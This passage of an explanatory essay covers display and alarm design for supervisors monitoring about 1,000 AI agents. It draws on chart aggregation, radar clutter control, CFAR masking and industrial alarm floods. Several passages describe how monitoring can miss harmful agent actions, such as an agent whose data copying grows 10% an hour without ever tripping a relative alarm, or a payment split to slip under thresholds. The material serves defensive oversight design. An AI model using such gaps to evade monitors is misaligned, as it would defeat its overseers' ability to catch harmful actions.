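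Jugel and colleagues prove that this chart is identical to one that uses every reading. Within a column, the line covers every pixel between its lowest and highest points, so the lowest and highest readings are enough to draw that part. The line crosses into the next column only once, from the last reading in one column to the first reading in the next. Without the first and last readings, the software joins the wrong points, and the errors are easiest to see where the record has gaps. The proof applies to single-colour lines without smoothed edges, and the columns must match the chart's actual pixels.

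*CSE442 Scalability*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives another example, a chart that needs only 2,653 points for a million readings.

An identical picture has the same faults as the original. The spike is only one pixel wide, so the supervisor may overlook it. A column where the load reached 100% once, for five seconds, looks the same as one where it swung between 2% and 100% for the whole 86 seconds. If the company has stored only one-minute averages, M4 cannot recover the spike, and the chart will peak at about 10%, the average for that minute.

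### Heat maps

A heat map can distinguish a single spike from constant swings because it shows how often each value occurred. In *Visualizing System Latency*, Gregg (2010) uses heat maps to show latency, the time a computer takes to answer a request. Time runs from left to right and latency from bottom to top. Each pixel covers a short period and a narrow range of latencies, and its shade shows how many requests fell within both.

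In one example, engineers added a cache of flash memory to a file server handling about 8,500 requests a second. Afterwards, the heat map had three bands, for responses from main memory, flash memory and disk. A line chart of the average would have shown only a small improvement, because most responses already came quickly from main memory. Dividing the record by time also matters. In *Latency Heat Maps*, Gregg describes a chart that combined two minutes of response times. It showed two clusters but hid their movement from second to second.

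The settings of a heat map can also hide rare events. If the busiest pixel gets the darkest shade and the others are shaded in proportion, a few very slow requests will be almost invisible. Gregg suggests a palette that exaggerates small differences, although the viewer can then no longer compare amounts by shade. One extremely slow request also stretches the vertical axis and squeezes everything else into a thin strip at the bottom. To avoid this, software can drop the slowest 0.1% of requests. That may be sensible for someone studying ordinary performance, but in the running example, dropping the most extreme 0.1% would remove 200 actions an hour, possibly including the two harmful ones.

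In a heat map of 1,000 agents, the vertical axis could show the number of files each agent opened. The ordinary agents would form a dark band, and an agent that opened 400 files would appear as a separate pixel above it. That pixel represents one agent, so the palette should make the difference between zero agents and one the easiest to see. The supervisor would need to be able to select the pixel to identify the agent. A heat map can also have a separate row for each unit if the screen has enough rows.

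### Finding changes that leave the picture the same

Every aggregate gives the same result for many different sets of data, so some changes will always be invisible. Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, provide a test for finding them. The designer makes a change to the data, draws the picture again and compares the two. If the data have changed in a way that matters but the viewer can see no difference, the change is a "confuser". In symbols, let r be the way the computer stores the data x, v the way it draws them and α the change. Then α is a confuser if

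v(r(α(x))) = v(r(x))

For a mean, one confuser is an agent that opens 500 extra files while 500 others each open one fewer. For a maximum, it is any change below the highest value, and for a count of harmful actions, replacing a small payment with a huge one. No aggregate can pass the test for every possible change, but the designer only has to check the events that the display must never hide. For example, the designer can insert a payment to an unknown account into yesterday's log and see whether anything on the screen changes.

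Kindlmann and Scheidegger also describe the reverse fault, in which the picture changes although the data have not. They call its cause a "hallucinator". Averages over time have this fault too, since the same five-second spike can appear as 7.7% in one pixel or 4.8% in two, depending on where the pixels begin. A language model's summaries of the same log may also vary, which makes comparisons harder. Kindlmann and Scheidegger's remaining principle is that the more important a change in the data is, the more noticeable the change in the picture should be. A supervisor may miss a slightly darker pixel even though software can detect it.

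People therefore have to look at the charts too. In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) showed people sets of 20 small charts, each with 50 data points. Nineteen charts contained random values from a normal distribution, and one had a flaw that affected 10, 15 or 20 of its points: a gap in the values, a spike of identical values or a cluster of outliers. The researchers recruited 32 people online and analysed the answers of 30, who found the flawed chart 49% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

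The settings made a large difference. In histograms, which group values into bins and draw a bar for each, people found the gap only 7% of the time with seven bins, the number a common default rule gives for 50 points. With 14 bins, they found it 36% of the time. No type of chart was best for everything. People found outliers most often with smooth density curves, 64% of the time, and found gaps least often with histograms. Heavier smoothing made the cluster of outliers easier to see in density curves but hid spikes.

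These results probably understate how hard it is for a supervisor to spot a flaw. At least a fifth of the points in each flawed chart were abnormal, and the participants knew that a flaw existed and what kind it was. Correll and colleagues note that one outlier among a million points may not be visible. However, a supervisor may know very well what a normal day looks like, while the participants had to compare 20 unfamiliar charts. The study supports the claim that reasonable-looking settings can hide large flaws, but its percentages don't apply to a dashboard.

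The researchers also wrote a program that tries a range of plausible bin counts, smoothing widths, dot sizes and shades, and picks the settings that make flawed data look most like clean data. A designer could reverse the search to find settings that make a listed event stand out. The program compares colours pixel by pixel, which is only a rough guide to what people notice.

Another automatic check compares a chart with the data behind it. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) applies this check to histograms, density curves and dot plots. Serious mismatches are rare when the data are smooth, but a histogram can misrepresent a sudden jump if no bin boundary is close to it. Such checks matter because viewers get no warning that a chart is misleading. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) describe charts that seem to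 support a plausible conclusion until someone examines the data and finds it false. They find that such errors can arise at every stage of an analysis.

A display for 1,000 agents will usually need several aggregates, because the events it must not hide are likely to include more than one of these kinds.

| Event | Aggregate that preserves it | Aggregate that can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent far from its usual level | Largest difference from usual, with the agent's name | Mean or 99th percentile |
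| Several dozen agents moderately off | Count beyond a set level, or higher criticism if the right level is unknown | Maximum |
| All agents slightly off | Mean | Maximum |
| More than 1% of agents far off | 99th percentile | Maximum, which may show only one of them |
| A few harmful actions among many | Count, with a link to each action | Percentage of harmless actions |
| One very large payment | Largest payment | Count of payments |
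| A fault in one group of agents | Separate rate for each group | Overall rate |
| A spike lasting a few seconds | Lowest and highest value in each pixel column, as in M4 | Average over time |
| Repeated swings or separate clusters of values | Heat map | Mean, or lowest and highest values alone |

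## Setting thresholds and alarms

A display with the right aggregates still needs thresholds that determine which values appear on the screen and which raise an alarm. A low threshold produces many false alarms, and a high one hides real events. A ship's officer makes this trade-off on every watch when adjusting the radar's controls for sea and rain clutter.

### Sea and rain clutter

Wave echoes are strongest near the ship, so the sea-clutter control, also called sensitivity time control, makes the receiver less sensitive to the echoes that arrive first and restores its sensitivity as echoes return from farther away. It weakens all echoes from the same distance equally. If waves half a mile away return echoes with a strength of up to 20, a yacht 15 and a cargo ship 200, any setting that removes all the wave echoes also removes the yacht's, though it can leave the cargo ship's.

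*Suppress Sea Clutter*, by the radar manufacturer JRC, warns users never to remove all the wave echoes at close range. ManualsLib's *Suppressing Sea Clutter* gives the usual advice, which is to turn the control until the clutter has disappeared to leeward but is still slightly visible to windward. It also cautions that the automatic setting can erase weak targets. Leaving the clutter on the screen is no safer, as the cluttered SPS-67 display on the USS Fitzgerald showed.

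A ship's radar beam has to be tall enough to reach other ships when its own ship rolls, so it also picks up rain, snow and hail. On the radar described by ManualsOnline, the rain control lowers the receiver's sensitivity, as the sea control does, but over a longer range. Many radars instead use a filter that keeps the front edge of each echo and removes the rest. This breaks a wide patch of rain into specks, while a ship inside the rain stays visible because it causes a sudden jump in echo strength. A small boat causes only a small jump and can vanish with the rain. *Seamanship*, published by the contractors' association IMCA, describes a ship's collision with a fishing boat. The ship's crew had made several mistakes in using the radar, including turning the rain control up substantially when it was not raining.

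A radar can meet the IMO standard and still lose a small boat among waves, because the standard's minimum detection ranges apply only in clutter-free conditions. In the Dutch government's copy of the standard, the assumed X-band reflection from a 10-metre boat is also half that of a typical navigation buoy. X-band is the shorter of the two wavelengths that ships commonly use.

Early on 21 August 2006, the ferry Pride of Bilbao either hit the yacht Ouzo south of the Isle of Wight or passed so close that its wash swamped or capsized the yacht. All three people on the yacht died. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB, 2009) found that the officer on watch had checked his radar three minutes before the lookout saw the yacht's lights. The yacht was then about a mile ahead but did not appear on the screen, which was on automatic sea-clutter control. Investigators later found no trace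 of the yacht in the recorded picture, even with hindsight.

MAIB gave four reasons why the radar had not detected the yacht: the use of automatic suppression without regular manual adjustment, the yacht's small radar cross-section, its poor reflector and the state of the sea. Manual adjustment might not have helped, because the radar experts MAIB consulted thought the ferry's radars were unlikely to have separated the yacht from the waves. MAIB's *Flyer to the Merchant Shipping Industry* still advises officers to switch routinely to manual control to look for small targets, which gives them another chance of finding one but does not guarantee it. In a separate MAIB case, the master of the Boxford adjusted the tuning and both clutter controls by hand after his lookout had reported a light. He still could not find the fishing vessel on the radar, and two minutes after the first report the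 lookout called the light "very close".

### A threshold that follows the clutter

An officer cannot readjust the controls for every patch of sea, so radars can adjust them automatically. ManualsOnline describes a marine radar whose automatic sea control depends on the average strength of the incoming echoes. Cell-averaging constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, a standard textbook method, uses a similar idea. Marine radars may not use this exact version, but its arithmetic is simple enough to show what can go wrong.

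The radar divides the distance along each bearing into short cells and tests them one at a time. For each cell, it averages the power in N nearby reference cells, usually skipping those right next to the tested cell because a strong echo can spill into them. It then multiplies the average by a fixed number, a, and reports a target if the power in the tested cell exceeds the result.

To find a, suppose that the clutter in every cell varies independently around the same mean power, m, and follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare. The chance that clutter alone exceeds a threshold T is then

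e^(−T ÷ m)

If the radar knew m, a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 would require a threshold of about 9.2m. But it has to estimate m from the reference cells, and when the estimate is too low, more clutter gets through. Averaging the chance of a false alarm over all the values that the reference cells could take gives

P = (1 + a ÷ N)^(−N)

and therefore

a = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 reference cells and P = 0.0001, a is about 12.5, compared with 9.2 if the mean were known. It is higher because the mean has to be estimated. With 32 cells the estimate is better, and a falls to 10.7.

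The mean power does not appear in the formula for P, so the false-alarm rate stays the same when the sea gets rougher. But the threshold rises with the waves, which lowers the detection rate, and a boat that was visible in a calm sea can disappear even though no one has changed a setting. Real sea clutter tends to have more strong spikes than an exponential distribution, so the true false-alarm rate can be higher than the formula predicts.

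### How a strong echo hides a weak one

Suppose a small boat returns a power of 30, and the clutter in each of the 16 reference cells has a power of 1. The threshold is 12.5, so the boat appears. Now a ship with a power of 50 enters one of the reference cells. The average rises to

(15 × 1 + 50) ÷ 16 ≈ 4.06

and the threshold rises to about 51. The boat vanishes, although neither its own echo nor the sea has changed. Engineers call this masking. If each cell is 150 metres deep and there are eight on each side, the ship can be more than a kilometre away from the boat it hides.

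Ships of equal strength can also hide one another, so the method works worst in busy waters, where the officer most needs it. If two ships are in each other's reference cells, each needs a power of about 53 to appear, instead of 12.5. With three, none appears, however strong the echoes are, because each ship's threshold then includes 0.78 times the power of each of the other two, or 1.56 times its own power in total.

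Using 32 reference cells would lower the threshold in the first example to 27, just low enough for the boat to appear. But a wider group of cells is more likely to include another ship or a stretch of coast.

Ordered-statistic CFAR deals with masking more directly. It sorts the reference cells by power and uses one of them, such as the 12th lowest of 16, instead of the average. Up to four strong ships can then fill the top four places without changing the estimate much. For the same false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 11.1 times the power of the chosen cell. In ordinary clutter, the 12th-lowest cell averages 1.3 times the mean clutter power, so the threshold averages 14.4 times the mean. With one strong ship among the reference cells, the threshold rises only to about 16.5 times the mean, and the boat stays on the screen.

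In open water, this method's threshold is about 15% higher than the cell-averaging one, so it can hide a boat that cell averaging would have shown. The radar also has to sort the reference cells for every cell it tests. The method protects the threshold from no more than four ships in the reference cells. If a fifth ship with a power of 50 enters them, the 12th-lowest value belongs to a ship, and the threshold jumps to about 550.

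Other versions average the cells on each side separately, which matters at the edge of a rain shower. Suppose the rain's echo is ten times as strong as the clutter outside it, and the rain covers the tested cell and half of the reference cells. The overall average is then too low for the rain, and the false-alarm rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 180. Using the higher of the two averages prevents most of these false alarms, but a ship with a strong echo on either side is then even more likely to mask a small boat. Using the lower average keeps a ship on one side from masking the boat but causes even more false alarms in the rain.

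An alarm on AI agents can have the same weakness if it compares each agent with its own recent average. Suppose an agent copies 10% more records each hour than the hour before, and the alarm sounds at 12.5 times the average of the previous 16 hours. After two days, the agent is copying almost 100 times as many records per hour as at the start. But each hour's figure is only about twice the recent average, so the alarm never sounds. A fixed upper limit would catch this, though it would need to be high enough to allow for the busiest legitimate agent.

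### Alarms when real events are rare

A detector with low error rates can still be useless to a supervisor. Suppose that, in the running example of 1,000 agents, it flags 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will raise about 1.9 true alarms and 2,000 false ones an hour. The supervisor will get an alarm every 1.8 seconds, and about one in 1,050 will be real.

If the supervisor can handle six alarms an hour and 1.9 of them are true, at most 4.1 of the 199,998 harmless actions can trigger a false alarm. The false-alarm rate therefore has to fall by a factor of nearly 500, to about 0.002%, without any loss of true alarms.

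Raising the threshold on the same detector won't achieve this, because it also removes true alarms. The table shows how many, assuming that the detector scores each action and that the scores of harmful and harmless actions are normally distributed with the same spread.

| False alarms an hour | Harmful actions caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 200 | 81% | 1 in 125 |
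| 60 | 71% | 1 in 44 |
| 20 | 60% | 1 in 18 |
| 5 | 47% | 1 in 6 |

At about six alarms an hour, the detector misses more than half of the harmful actions, and most of its alarms are still false. Real scores may not follow normal distributions, particularly at the extremes, so a company would need to measure these figures on its own agents.

Adding a second detector can work better than raising the threshold. If both detectors have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, and the system raises an alarm only when both flag an action, the pair produces 20 false alarms an hour and catches 90% of harmful actions, compared with 60% at the higher threshold. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because detectors that use the same language model or learned from the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes.

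The supervisor can also lower the threshold from time to time, much as MAIB advises officers to do with their clutter controls. Allowing 60 false alarms an hour instead of five raises the share of harmful actions caught from 47% to 71%, so reviewing the extra 55 or so actions each hour would find about one more harmful action every two hours. Reviewing 55 random unflagged actions an hour would find one roughly every 3,400 hours. A later review doesn't help when the harm is immediate, but it could still catch a payment that the bank can stop within half an hour.

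### Alarm floods

Refineries and chemical plants have long dealt with too many alarms, usually because engineers add them one at a time as they think of new things that could go wrong. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, warns in *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* that the number of alarms can eventually itself cause failures. Each alarm may be sensible, but a single fault can set off many of them.

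*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation of the accident in Wales on 24 July 1994. There were so many alarms in the emergency that the operators could not respond effectively, and the control-room screens did not give them the overview of the process that they needed.

The alarms were one of several problems. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE's summary does not establish that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion.

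Explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, on 25 September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas human-factors organisation, the plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. According to an account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, investigators from Esso, which ran the plant, once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift during an incident, or about 12 a minute.

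Most of the alarm limits that plants now use come from two documents, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 is a guide whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Human Factors 101, it allows an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that covers the whole life of an alarm system. It was written partly because of the link between poor alarm management and accidents, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021).

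The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both documents to define an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. By this definition, the detector that raises 2,000 false alarms an hour causes a permanent flood, at about 33 times the threshold of ten in ten minutes.

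The equipment supplier Emerson lists typical targets for each operator:

| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Under 5 on any day | Over 5 |

Emerson's daily target equals two alarms every ten minutes, twice the rate in EEMUA 191. Longford's usual 300 to 400 alarms a day would have exceeded that target but stayed below the level that requires action, even if a single operator had received them all. Operators there were still ignoring alarms, so a moderate rate is not enough if the alarms are not worth answering. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be useful and have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry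 it out.

The daily average can also hide a flood. Suppose 100 alarms arrive in one ten-minute period and 44 in the rest of the day. The total of 144 averages one every ten minutes, which EEMUA 191 allows. The flood takes up one of the day's 144 ten-minute periods, or 0.7%, which meets Emerson's target of less than 1%. The flood shows up only in the maximum number of alarms in any ten minutes.

It is unclear how closely these limits match what people can handle. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post, mentions a study in which operators were overloaded at 20 or more alarms an hour if they also made more than 14 control adjustments an hour. This is weak evidence because the post does not identify the study. A suitable limit also depends on how long each alarm takes. Six an hour leaves ten minutes for each, which may be plenty for checking a valve but too little for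 working out why an AI agent changed a database.

### How each remedy can hide an event again

Meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by 90%, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016). Many companies struggle to do this without making operators less aware of the plant's state. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., cites the psychologist Robert Sorkin's advice to consider the person and the alarm as one system. Operators can miss more events after a cut, even when the alarm list looks much better.

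Assigning priorities keeps every alarm on the list but ranks some above others. Emerson gives a typical split of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. In the running example, six alarms an hour add up to 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the detector catches 95% of harmful actions at that rate, about 15 of the alarms are real, but this split allows only two or three to be high priority. At least 12 harmful actions are then further down the list, mixed with false alarms. The company can mark more alarms as high priority, but that makes the label less useful.

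Grouping combines alarms that seem to have the same cause. If a database fails and 300 agents report errors, the supervisor needs only one alarm. But one of those agents may have reacted to the error by deleting records, and the summary "database error, 300 agents" would hide that. The display should show the most serious event in each group, and the alarm should sound again when a different kind of event joins the group.

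Suppression removes alarms altogether. The Instrumentation Tools post lists several methods, which differ in their effects. Eclipsing removes a "high" alarm when the "high-high" alarm for the same measurement sounds, which loses very little information. A debounce timer holds back an alarm until the condition has lasted for a set time, so the alarm doesn't flicker on and off. But a ten-second timer would prevent an alarm when an agent copies an entire customer table in five seconds. Suppression by operating mode could turn off copying alarms during a nightly backup, but an agent sending the same data elsewhere during that time would also go unreported.

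Load shedding automatically drops less important alarms during a flood. This helps if all the alarms come from one fault, but a second, unrelated fault may start with a minor alarm that is dropped and gets no attention. Shelving lets the supervisor silence an alarm for a while, but people forget they have done it. An automatic time limit helps, as does a visible list of every alarm the system is holding back, like the filter status on a radar screen.

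Escalation by severity uses a lower threshold for actions that could do more harm. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of checking it, the system should raise an alarm when

p × L > c

Suppose a check costs $5. A $50 refund is then worth checking if the chance of harm is above 10%, and a $1 million payment if the chance is above one in 200,000. The average rate of harm in the running example is one in 100,000, which is above the threshold for the $1 million payment, so the supervisor would check every payment of that size unless there was good evidence that it was safe.

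This can protect the most dangerous actions while catching slightly fewer of the other harmful ones. If the agents make 200 large payments an hour, the original threshold, with its 1% false-alarm rate, produces two false alarms an hour for them and catches 95% of the harmful ones. That leaves four of the six alarms for all other actions. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the detector would then catch about 42% of the other harmful actions, compared with 47% if all actions had the same threshold.

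The method also depends on estimating the loss correctly. A thief who splits $1 million into 10,000 payments of $100 raises the threshold for each payment from one in 200,000 to one in 20. The system therefore needs a running total for each recipient, and even that fails if the thief uses many accounts.

Escalation can also mean passing an unanswered alarm to a second person, which helps if the first is busy or has overlooked it. It does not help if the first person has answered the alarm and wrongly dismissed it. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about once in ten times, or at best once in 100 with exceptional care in design and training. At the one-in-ten rate, even with a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions, about one in seven harmful actions goes unstopped. If a single payment could ruin the company,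 the system should hold it until someone approves it, whatever the detector's score.

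## Measuring and reducing display clutter

Display clutter makes it harder for a supervisor to find the alarms worth answering among the other marks on a screen. Software can score how busy a screen looks, but people don't always miss the most on the screens that look busiest.

### Three definitions of clutter

Clutter is most commonly defined as too many items. Moacdieh and Sarter trace this definition to a well-known effect in visual search, that people take longer to find an item when they have more items to look through. Other researchers define clutter as poor organisation, so the same 100 symbols can be cluttered in one arrangement and not in another. Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues proposed a third definition in 2005, under which a display is cluttered when its excess items, or the way it shows or arranges them, make people perform worse at some task.

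The performance definition is the most useful for designing supervisors' displays but the hardest to apply, because the same screen may be cluttered for a new supervisor but not an experienced one, or for someone looking for a single wrong payment but not someone checking the day's total. Useful information can also be clutter under this definition. *A Model of Clutter for Complex, Multivariate Geospatial Displays* (Lohrenz, Trafton and colleagues, 2009) notes that on maps the word often refers to too much useful information.

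*An integrated measure of display clutter based on feature content* (Pankok and Kaber, 2018) summarises a 2015 review by Moacdieh and Sarter, which lists four ways to measure clutter: image analysis, performance tests, people's ratings and eye tracking. Image analysis takes the least effort because software can score a draft display before anyone has used it.

### Feature congestion

Rosenholtz and colleagues' measure, feature congestion, is based on how easily a designer could add a new item that stands out. If a screen already contains every colour, for example, a designer can't make an alert stand out by giving it a new one.

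The software first converts the picture to a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. It then makes several copies at different levels of blur, to capture both fine and coarse detail. Around each point, it measures how much colour and brightness contrast vary, and a later version also measures the orientation of edges. Finally, it combines these measurements across features and blur levels and averages them over the picture.

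Brightness alone is enough to show why variation matters. If the surroundings have an average brightness of m and a standard deviation of s, a new symbol of brightness x stands out by

|x − m| ÷ s

Suppose a symbol has a brightness of 70 and its surroundings average 50. If the standard deviation of the surrounding brightness is 5, the symbol is four standard deviations from the average and easy to see. If it is 20, the symbol is only one standard deviation away and blends in. The local clutter score is therefore based on the standard deviation, s. Colour has three components, so for colour the software instead uses the size of a three-dimensional cloud of values.

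### The C3 model

Lohrenz and colleagues' model, color-clustering clutter (C3), treats a picture as a set of coloured patches. Starting with the most common colour, the software groups neighbouring pixels whose colours people could barely tell apart. It then draws a polygon around each group and calculates how densely pixels of that colour fill it:

density of a patch = sum over its colours of (1 − E ÷ M) × N ÷ A

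Here N is the number of pixels of a given colour, E is that colour's distance from the patch's main colour, M is the largest possible distance, and A is the polygon's area. If 80 of a polygon's 100 pixels have exactly the main colour and the other 20 belong to other patches, the density is 0.8. The picture's colour density, D, is the average of the patch densities, weighted by area.

The software also measures the colour difference along every border between patches. The average, weighted by the length of each border, is the saliency, S. The two figures then give a score:

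C3 = 15 × (1 − D) × e^(−6.3 × e^(−S ÷ 10))

Saliency affects the clutter score much more when colour density is low. At a density of 0.4, increasing saliency from 20 to 50 raises the score from 3.8 to 8.6. At a density of 0.9, the same increase raises it only from 0.6 to 1.4, because a picture made of a few solid patches looks simple even if their colours clash.

Lohrenz and colleagues tested the model against people's ratings of clutter. In the first experiment, 57 students rated 58 maps and diagrams, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with C3. The researchers had chosen the values 6.3 and 10 to fit those ratings, so they tested the same values in a second experiment, in which 55 other students rated 54 aeronautical charts. The correlation rose to 0.86, compared with 0.75 for feature congestion.

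The second result is stronger evidence, but the choice of charts probably contributed to it. The researchers used C3 to pick 18 charts with low scores, 18 with medium and 18 with high, which left gaps between the groups. The average ratings were 2.1 for the low group, 6.3 for the medium and 7.1 for the high. Within the high group, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.3. Most of that comes from one chart with a repeating squiggle pattern, which C3 scored at 9.0 and people rated at only 3.2. Without that chart, the correlation is still about −0.1. The scores within the group covered a narrow range, which tends to weaken any correlation. Even so, the experiment shows only that C3 can tell a plain chart from a busy one. It doesn't show that C3 can rank busy displays, which is what a supervisor's screen will usually be.

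### Why ratings are not enough

A good clutter score doesn't show that a display includes the information its operators need, since even a blank screen could get one. The chart that misled the crew of the Vestas Wind would probably have looked uncluttered to most people.

Both measures also fail to account for what the marks mean, so neither score changes if a harmful agent and a harmless one swap places on the screen. Lohrenz and colleagues call search performance the ultimate test of a clutter model, and report that in separate experiments C3 also predicted how long people took to find targets.

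Other measures have a mixed record. In the studies that Pankok and Kaber collected, the correlation between feature congestion and search time was 0.27 in a 2009 experiment and near zero in one from 2013. For edge density (the share of pixels that lie on an edge), the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. When people ranked pictures by how cluttered they looked, the correlation with search time was above 0.7, but pilots' clutter ratings hardly predicted how well they flew. A measure that predicts performance on one task may not predict it on another.

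Another difficulty is that a clutter score based partly on how much people look at a screen could favour a screen they avoid. In Pankok and Kaber's own experiment, twenty people in a driving simulator answered questions by looking at a navigation screen. The cluttered version had edges on 10.6% of its pixels and the simpler one on 3.4%, yet drivers strayed from the centre of the lane by an average of 26 centimetres with both. Pankok and Kaber also calculated a combined clutter score by multiplying edge density and ratings by how long and how often a driver looked at the screen. Higher scores went with slightly better driving. They suggest this was because busy drivers avoided looking at cluttered screens.

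### Density, organisation and time pressure

Moacdieh and Sarter's 2017 experiment measured what people missed as well as how long they took. Twenty engineering students searched a mock graphics program for an icon they had already learned to recognise. The screen held either 119 icons or about 40, which were either grouped by function in labelled boxes or scattered at random. The analysis used three searches per student for each combination of conditions, and the icon appeared exactly once in each of these searches. In other trials it was missing or repeated, so the students had to check the whole screen.

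Half the searches also involved time pressure. A voice counted the seconds, faster answers earned more points, and the top three scorers won up to $75.

The table combines the searches with and without time pressure. The times follow from the averages and differences that Moacdieh and Sarter report.

| Display | Clutter rating (0 to 10) | Average search time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 icons, grouped | 3.0 | 4.0 seconds | 4 in 120 |
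| About 40 icons, scattered | 4.7 | 5.4 seconds | 4 in 120 |
| 119 icons, grouped | 6.2 | 8.2 seconds | 1 in 120 |
| 119 icons, scattered | 8.5 | 11.4 seconds | 20 in 120 |

The clutter ratings rose with search time but not with errors. The students rated the crowded, grouped screen as more cluttered than the sparse, scattered one and took longer to search it, but they made no more errors on it. The difference between one error and four is too small to mean much. Errors became common only when the screen was both crowded and disorganised. Every error was a wrong report that the icon was missing or that there was more than one.

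Time pressure made the searches about a second faster on average. On the crowded, scattered screen, errors rose from 7 in 60 to 13 in 60, but the overall effect of pressure on errors was not statistically significant. Moacdieh and Sarter suggest that the task was too simple for stress to do harm, citing their earlier, more complex experiments in aviation and medicine, in which people under high stress missed significantly more.

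Eye-tracking data from 17 of the students help explain the benefit of grouping. On the grouped screens, the students could often tell at a glance whether a box could contain the icon, and skip the rest of the box if it couldn't. On the scattered screens, they looked at more places and spent slightly longer on each.

However, they knew exactly which icon to look for. A supervisor watching for any harmful action may not know which box to check, so grouping may help less.

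### Filtering, grouping and layering

Filtering removes items from the screen, which shortens the search but makes any hidden event impossible to find. Grouping here means putting related items together without merging them, so everything stays visible.

In the experiment, going from about 40 scattered icons to 119 added 6 seconds to search time, or nearly 0.08 seconds per icon. Grouping the 119 icons saved 3.2 seconds. If search time rises steadily with the number of icons, a designer would have to remove roughly 40 scattered icons to save as much. Designers should therefore try grouping first, although it requires categories that the supervisor already understands.

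Layering lets the supervisor switch whole sets of items on and off. On an electronic chart, for example, an officer can add depths or place names when needed. As with filters, the risk is that the supervisor won't see an event in a layer that is switched off, so the permanent base layer of official charts is a sensible precaution. But removing nothing is also risky. Lohrenz and colleagues cite a survey in which pilots said they would turn off a moving-map display altogether if it seemed too cluttered.

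A layer can also cover what lies beneath it. Cardenas (2026), in *Effects of Head Mounted Display Clutter, Transparency, and Optical Distance*, had 30 people steer a virtual speedboat between islands while a headset showed a map and instruments in front of the scene. Some trials added four irrelevant items, such as a weather icon and a battery indicator. These nearly doubled the number of times people came within 8 metres of an island or other hazard when the display was opaque, but did not increase it when the display was half transparent.

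On average, though, people took longer to finish the course with the half-transparent display and found it more mentally demanding. Cardenas suggests that they slowed down because they could see the hazards more clearly or because they found the map harder to read. Headset displays are an extreme case, but a pop-up alert on an ordinary screen can also hide the mark it refers to.

### Dimming and highlighting

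Dimming leaves every item in place but makes the less important ones fainter. In *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested dimming with 27 experienced US Navy personnel in a simulated air-defence task. A program continually assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Participants' responses to threats were 25% more timely with dimming, and 25 of the 27 preferred it.

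The program used rules of thumb and could be wrong. Participants spot-checked its assessments, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged threatening. This suggests that they used the program to decide which aircraft to look at first, rather than to decide which were threatening. If the program had removed symbols instead of dimming them, participants could not have checked those aircraft.

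At five seconds per item, however, a supervisor needs about four minutes to check 50 dimmed items and about 79 minutes to check 950, the number dimmed if a dashboard dims all but 50 of 1,000 agents. The supervisor can then check only a sample, so the Navy experiment's result may not hold for a display of that size. Dimmed symbols also have to remain legible, since a supervisor can't check a symbol that is too faint to read.

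Highlighting instead makes a few important items stand out and leaves the rest unchanged. It works because the highlighted item is unusual. If a dashboard marks one agent in red, the supervisor can find it almost at once, but if 5% of 1,000 agents are red, the supervisor has 50 red marks to search. Highlighting can also raise a screen's clutter score, because strong colour differences add to the saliency in C3. In the earlier example with a density of 0.4, raising the saliency from 20 to 25 raises the score from 3.8 to 5.4. A designer trying to lower the score might therefore remove the one red mark the supervisor needs. The supervisor may also miss a highlight that appears while they are looking elsewhere, an effect known as change blindness.

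Symbol size also matters. In *Development of a quantitative measurement on visual clutter in see through display*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 60 pilots search for a symbol on a simulated cockpit display. They increased clutter by enlarging everything on the display rather than by adding items.

| Share of pixels in use | Average search time | Searches longer than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
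| 2.14% | 2.8 seconds | 1% |
| 3.26% | 2.6 seconds | 4% |
| 4.49% | 3.6 seconds | 7% |
| 5.91% | 5.4 seconds | 20% |

The recommended limit of 3.87% is only the midpoint between the experiment's second and third levels. The experiment does not show that performance suddenly drops there, and the figure applies to symbols over a moving outside view. The experiment also found that making every symbol larger can slow people down, so a minimum symbol size is best kept for events that the display must never hide.

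### Too many ships on AIS

Marine radar combines several of these remedies. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) can fill a screen in busy waters because every ship that broadcasts its position adds a symbol. The International Maritime Organization's radar standard sets the minimum number of targets a system must be able to handle, based on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume.

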